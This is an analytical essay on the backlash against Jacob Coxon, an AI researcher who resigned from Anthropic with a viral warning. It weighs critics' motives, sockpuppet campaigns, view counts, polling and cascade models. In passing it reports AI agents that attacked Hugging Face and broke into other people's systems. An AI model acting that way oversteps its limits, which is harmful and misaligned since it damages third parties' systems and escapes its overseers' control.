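Only one of the eight critics in the table runs a company that trains frontier models. This seems to be only weak evidence against the theory, because very few people run such companies. Of the five heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, one attacked Coxon. The other seven critics come from thousands of prominent people who could have done the same. Frontier executives therefore look more hostile by proportion, though the comparison is unreliable because it depends on one man's temperament.

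Musk is the only critic whose position resembles that of an actor in the experiments. He also had ordinary reasons for hostility. In July he had admitted that Anthropic was ahead, writing that no company had released a model as good as its best, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. A competitor in second place might enjoy a scandal at the leader. But Anthropic is also his customer. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's filings with the US financial regulator show agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from his company SpaceX, which therefore does better if Anthropic keeps training large models.

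A few days later, Amodei published his essay, and Musk supported it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Musk had treated the idea that AI was moving too fast as suspicious when it came from a man who had quit, but he endorsed a version of it from a man who was still building AI, so he apparently didn't object to the idea itself. In Monin's experiments, actors likewise preferred the obedient person to the rebel.

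This is the best evidence that any outsider felt resentment, but it isn't strong. Musk's suspicion was partly about whether the account was real, and nobody could mistake Amodei, a famous executive, for a fake account. Amodei's proposal would also let xAI keep training models, while Coxon's might not. Musk therefore had good reasons to prefer Amodei's proposal even if he felt no guilt.

The critics' remarks about Coxon also fit resentment poorly. The theory predicts complaints that he was self-righteous or thought himself better than everyone else. Musk, Thayer and Sacks suggested instead that someone else was using him, or that he was acting out a plan. Their real targets seem to be the organisations they imagine behind him, such as Anthropic, the Democrats or the AI safety movement. Sacks's first demand was to stop Anthropic's listing, which would hurt the company but not Coxon.

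The replies also show that the theory's prediction about observers depends on an assumption. People with no part in a task should admire someone who refuses it only if they think there was something wrong with the task. In the experiments, observers could see why the rebel had refused, and most presumably agreed that accusing someone because of his race would be wrong. Tenbarge thinks the danger Coxon described is imaginary, so from her point of view he gave up his job over nothing.

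### Organised hostility and organised support

Some mockery of people like Coxon comes from paid campaigns. Lorenz and Johnston link several fake accounts to a political fundraising group with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. One account, called "Doomers are dumb", began posting relentlessly about AI, apparently in October 2025. It argued with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who said he had quit his job to spread warnings on Twitter. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day.

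"Jonathan Doomer" is a caricature of a researcher who leaves an AI lab on principle, and his creators seem to have invented him long before Coxon resigned. Whoever wrote his lines may have felt no discomfort about AI. Readers who see a sneer on X about researchers who resign can't easily tell whether it comes from an offended engineer, a stranger who finds it funny, or someone paid to write it.

Campaigners worried about AI organise publicity too, and more openly. In July 2026 nearly 60 video makers moved into a Berkeley conference centre for a month-long course on spreading concern about AI, partly funded by MIRI, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. Each had to post a short video every day or leave. Musk had a point about groundwork, in that campaigners had spent months trying to get the public's attention. But nothing in the account connects Coxon with the course, which was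 a public event with a website and so doesn't fit the description of a secret operation well.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, and Sanders cited Coxon in support of it the morning after the thread. Musk first replied that evening. By then the thread was part of a fight over legislation, which gives people like Thayer enough motive to attack it. Alexander Muse acknowledges in his column that even Sacks didn't think Sanders had planned any of this.

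### The earlier leavers

There are far fewer published examples of outsiders questioning the motives of Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Hitzig than of outsiders questioning Coxon's, which makes his case harder to interpret. People may have resented the other four less, or fewer people may have noticed them.

The second explanation fits the view counts better. paddo put Coxon's thread at 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. The first seven people in the table are well-known figures who doubted Coxon, or one for every 24 million views. At that rate, Leike's 6.1 million views would produce 0.25 such critics on average, with about a 78 percent chance of none. For Sharma's letter, which had roughly a million views in its first two days, the expected number is 0.04. So even if outsiders were as suspicious of Leike and Sharma as of Coxon, we shouldn't expect to find a famous person calling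 either of them a plant.

The calculation assumes that hostility grows in proportion to views, which is doubtful. Very popular posts reach people who know nothing about the subject, and the popularity itself can look suspicious, as it did to Musk. Both effects would give Coxon more critics per view and make the earlier silence even less informative.

The earlier leavers were also harder to accuse of the same things. Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in his field, so nobody could say he had come from nowhere or compare him to a technician. Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment, and his complaint was about that work. Coxon had a new account, had worked at Anthropic only briefly and made a very broad claim, so people who wanted to doubt him had more to criticize.

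This suggests a way to separate the critics' reasons from their feelings. When the next well-known researcher with a long record resigns, the same sceptics should show little suspicion of him if they are responding to real grounds for doubt. If they are responding to the political threat, they will find some other fault with him, provided that lawmakers quote him. If they feel accused, the suspicion should come mainly from people who build frontier models, regardless of his record or whether lawmakers have read his post.

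## Whether resentment spreads to the wider public

Most people who read Coxon's thread had never worked on AI, so the theory alone doesn't predict that they would resent him. Resentment could still spread to them if those who use or profit from AI products feel that he was accusing them too, or if those who feel no guilt repeat an accusation against him that they heard from someone they trust.

### Users and shareholders

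Anyone who pays for a chatbot helps fund the race Coxon condemned, and anyone with a pension may own a small stake in the companies running it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November probably spread that ownership further. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an AFP interview with Coxon.

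The grocery-shop experiment by Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen gives a rough idea of how many people would have to feel implicated before a whole audience turned against a principled person. People who had declined to sign the petition preferred the money-saving Tim by 0.67 points, and the others preferred the environmentally minded Tim by the same amount. If a fraction p of the public feels implicated, the average preference for the principled Tim is:

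−0.67p + 0.67(1 − p) = 0.67(1 − 2p)

This stays positive until p reaches one half. If the numbers carried over to Coxon, people on average would prefer someone who acted out of self-interest only if more than half of the public felt accused. The numbers probably don't carry over exactly, because the participants had turned down a specific request a few minutes earlier, which implicates a person far more directly than using a chatbot does.

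Coxon has also given users little reason to feel accused. Unlike a vegetarian, who refuses the food her neighbour is eating, he hasn't asked the public to give up anything. At a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, he recommended that ordinary users keep using chatbots, which he called a useful technology, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

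Polls don't show users consistently defending AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), a poll from March, 62 percent of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47 percent of the whole public. Users may view AI more favorably because they want to justify using it, but it is at least as likely that people who dislike AI avoid it. In an older YouGov poll, however, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Users who felt accused would be more likely to play the danger down.

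Shareholders have more to lose if Coxon gets the slowdown he wants. But they can oppose him to protect their savings without feeling guilty, so we would learn little about the theory from their hostility.

### Repeating someone else's accusation

TRT Haber (2026), a Turkish news site, collected some of the immediate replies to the thread from well-known outsiders. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wrote that we are taking bigger risks than most people realise. The writer Alex Berenson wanted a global commission, the political commentator Krystal Ball called the thread another dire warning from inside the industry, and Bill Ackman found it worrying. None of them put Coxon down, which is roughly what the theory predicts for observers, though people can be alarmed about AI without admiring him.

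Ackman also shared Parker Thayer's claim that the resignation might be part of a campaign, apparently after calling the thread worrying. He probably shared it because he found the suspicion plausible, rather than because he had discovered something to feel guilty about in between.

Experiments suggest that suspicion about a speaker's motives can damage the speaker among people with no stake in the matter. Barnes and colleagues found that attacks on a scientist's motives weakened belief in the scientist's claim, and Berry, Silver and Shaw found that a whistleblower with doubtful motives earned no extra moral credit. An attack on Coxon's motives could have both effects.

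These experiments don't test the social part of the process, because participants read about the supposed bad motives in materials the experimenters had written, rather than hearing about them from a politician or podcast host they had followed for years. A better test would show people a researcher's resignation letter and Thayer's accusation, and randomly attribute the accusation to a prominent Republican, a prominent Democrat or nobody. If trust in the accuser matters, Republicans should think worst of the researcher when the accuser is a Republican.

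Polls by political group offer a weaker hint. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. People may well have taken cues from their own side, but the gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. The polls show no sign that critics such as Thayer and Sacks made conservatives more dismissive of the danger, although they could have kept conservatives' concern from rising as liberals' did.

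### How far the posts travelled

Lichtenberg gives the view counts for Leike and Sharma, and Kleine Zeitung gives them for Coxon's thread. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) covers a later post by Coxon about Anthropic's share sale.

| Post | Views | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Published 10 September 2026 |
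| Mrinank Sharma, 9 February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours after posting |
| Jacob Coxon, 8 September 2026 | More than 90 million | 24 hours after posting |
| The same thread | 171 million | About 16 September 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon on a chart for investors, 13 November 2026 | More than 1 million | Published 14 November 2026 |

Early view counts give the best comparison. Coxon's September thread had more than 90 times as many views after one day as Sharma's letter had after two. By November, Coxon was famous and had hundreds of thousands of followers, but his post that month did only about as well as Sharma's letter. The size of the September audience was therefore probably due more to timing than to any lasting interest in Coxon.

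His message had 171 million views on X, which Kleine Zeitung misreported as 171 million readers. Someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views without reading it. The count also includes hostile viewers, and Musk's suspicious replies must have sent many of his followers to the thread.

Likes and reposts at least require a decision, but the reason for it is hard to determine. Sharma's letter drew about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, and people repost things to endorse them, mock them or spread news. A person who likes a post saying that AI could kill everyone might agree with the forecast, admire the author's courage or want to save the post for later. X shows no count of dislikes, so readers who despise the author usually aren't counted.

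### The political response

Politicians mostly treated the warning as news about AI. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. In the UK, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

Lichtenberg also counts Bernie Sanders's legislation as part of the response, although it predates the resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that on 15 September Sanders was on the same program as Steve Bannon, the right-wing former adviser to Trump, at a Washington forum called the "Pro-Human Assembly". Bannon and Sanders agree about very little else, so party loyalty doesn't fully determine who listens to warnings about AI. Trump rejected a ban on superintelligence because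 he wants America to lead the AI race.

Lawmakers also became easier to reach. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who said he used to struggle for their attention. When Soares later went to Washington to meet one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Around the start of October, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Mowshowitz also quotes a spectator who wrote that every senator seemed to want new legislation soon. Soares and the spectator are both sympathetic to the cause, so they may have seen more agreement than there was.

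Senators invited Kokotajlo to testify, which suggests that they took someone who had left on principle seriously as an expert. But the hearing was about AI agents that had broken into other people's systems, and politicians can respect a witness because he is useful to them, so the invitation doesn't directly show whether they admire people who resign.

### What pollsters have asked

Pollsters have asked many questions about AI and the people who run AI companies since 8 September 2026, but no published result seems to show what the public thinks of Coxon or of researchers who resign over safety.

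Trust in AI companies' leaders is very low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust in them at all, 29 percent had "not so much" and only 24 percent had some or a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Johnson wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (October 2026) that most voters don't trust the companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

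Some people who distrust the executives surely side with the researcher who quit, but others may not. A reader who thinks that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, as Kat Tenbarge does, can distrust Amodei and Coxon for the same reason. Another reader might dislike the companies because of what AI could do to her job and have no opinion of a young man who quit one. A pollster could compare public trust in the two groups by asking half of a sample how much they trust AI company leaders and the other half how much they trust researchers who have resigned from those companies in protest.

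The closest polls come to the resignation is the substance of the warning. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results:

| Chance that AI destroys humanity | All | Trump voters | Democratic voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
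| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |

Blaze Media labels the last two columns "right" and "left", based on respondents' votes in the 2024 presidential election. Of all respondents, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced models, and 31 percent wanted it to continue. The firm asked the same questions in the UK, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 percent across the six countries, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax.

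Roughly half of the public in several countries wanted something like the pause that Coxon thought might be necessary. They are therefore likely to agree with him, but they may not like him.

### Why a large audience proves little

A claim can get a lot of attention because it is true and important, but also because other people are already talking about it. Kuran and Sunstein call the second process an availability cascade. It depends on people judging how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which is why flying seems more dangerous in the week after a plane crash. A vivid claim makes a risk easier to imagine, and everyone who repeats it keeps the example fresh for others.

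In an availability cascade about AI, the size of the reaction wouldn't show that Coxon is right. He could still be right, because true warnings can start cascades too.

A related idea, the information cascade, shows how little a crowd can add even if everyone in it is sensible. Suppose a claim is either true or false, and each person has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time. People announce their opinions one after another, and each hears all the earlier ones. The first person goes by her hunch. If the second agrees with her, the third should ignore his own hunch, because two opinions outweigh one, and everybody after him should do the same. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. (A second person whose hunch conflicts with the first opinion is evenly torn, and I assume here that he would announce his own hunch.)

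The first two people are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.31

A crowd of a million people would therefore be wrong 31 percent of the time, hardly better than one person going by a hunch, who is wrong 40 percent of the time. If 1,001 people voted without hearing one another, the majority would almost never be wrong. A crowd's accuracy depends on how many people judged the question independently, and we can't learn that from the view count on a viral post.

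Sharma and Leike had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. The danger from AI didn't grow ninetyfold between February and September, so the size of a warning's audience is a poor measure of the danger. The critics' comment "Seems like a setup" also spread widely on X, but its popularity isn't evidence of a setup.

The physician Vinay Prasad argues in *There will always be an AI whistleblower* that people at AI companies hold a range of views, and that those who expect the most harm are the most likely to quit and to attract reporters. He asks what the average employee believes. This is a fair question about resignations, but it applies less to the July letter, which more than a thousand people signed without leaving. His argument doesn't require questioning anyone's honesty, although his site also carries the jibe that a man who expects the end of the world should be on a beach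 and not looking for a job.

### Opinion had already turned

Public opinion of AI had worsened before Coxon wrote anything. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 and close to the 40 percent of 2023. Only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In May, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reported that 71 percent held that view. In August, McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

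The best-timed poll came out on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. Coxon posted his thread in the evening, so nearly all of these voters must have answered before they could have read it.

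People had also turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Lichtenberg reports that three trackers found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. At least 71 percent opposed having one in their own area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. People fighting a data centre near their homes have reason to cheer anyone who embarrasses Anthropic, whether or not they think that person is brave.

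The resignation doesn't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much. In August, 36 percent of people polled by Reuters/Ipsos thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and in September 39 percent did. If both samples were about the same size, a gap of up to nearly four points could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

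Attention to AI changed much more. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. According to Mowshowitz, the pollster David Shor wrote that autumn that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. This pattern fits the idea of an availability cascade, because the warning seems to have made people think more about a worry they already had.

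Coxon's thread spread much further than Sharma's letter. The earlier change in opinion can't fully explain this, because the letter appeared just as opposition to data centres was becoming a majority view. Between the letter and the thread, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Forlini's suggestion that the attack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Coxon also gave interviews to major news organisations on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

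### Whether the critics' suspicions changed the response

The strongest evidence for the critics appeared on 24 September, when Pirate Wires reported on Coxon's dealings with a public relations firm. If the report had discredited the warning, we might expect signs of that in the following weeks. Quinnipiac's poll, published six days later, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. There is no earlier figure for the same question, but this does not look like a collapse in public concern. The Senate hearing took place at about the same time. Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to slow down, judged that the critics' usual tactics were having "diminishing returns".

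In October, suspicion of hidden money seemed to fall mainly on the industry. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' political action committees (Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 2026). Guardrails Action campaigns for strict AI regulation, so it may have chosen questions that favored its cause. But people who think AI companies are buying influence should be less receptive to the claim that the companies' opponents are running a covert campaign.

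The abuse of Coxon doesn't seem to have deterred other researchers from leaving publicly. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and wrote that AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz reports his statement without mentioning any hostile replies.

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." When Reich said he could take the moral high ground, Coxon conceded that he could, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people mocked him on social media for these remarks, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

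Anticipated moral reproach doesn't explain this ridicule well. A man who admits that he likes money and won't give it up for a principle isn't claiming to be better than anyone, so he should have seemed less threatening than before. People apparently objected to his inconsistency, which they could do without a guilty conscience. Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic and might go back, which should make his resignation less of a reproach to those who stayed.

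Others continued to argue with Coxon about AI. On 13 November he posted a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors, which he took as evidence that its training methods were improving at an accelerating rate. Omar Khattab of MIT said the chart had no content because, according to a footnote, the positions of the points were only illustrative. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was standard legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. The dispute was technical, and neither man's reported comments touched on Coxon's motives. Infobae does mention that two months after Amodei discussed him on CNN, one site, ORIENS, still considered it officially unconfirmed that Coxon had ever worked at Anthropic.

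The critics' suspicions therefore seem to have had little effect on how worried the public was about AI or how willing politicians were to act. They may have hurt Coxon's reputation, particularly among people who trust Musk or Sacks, but without a poll about him we can't tell by how much.
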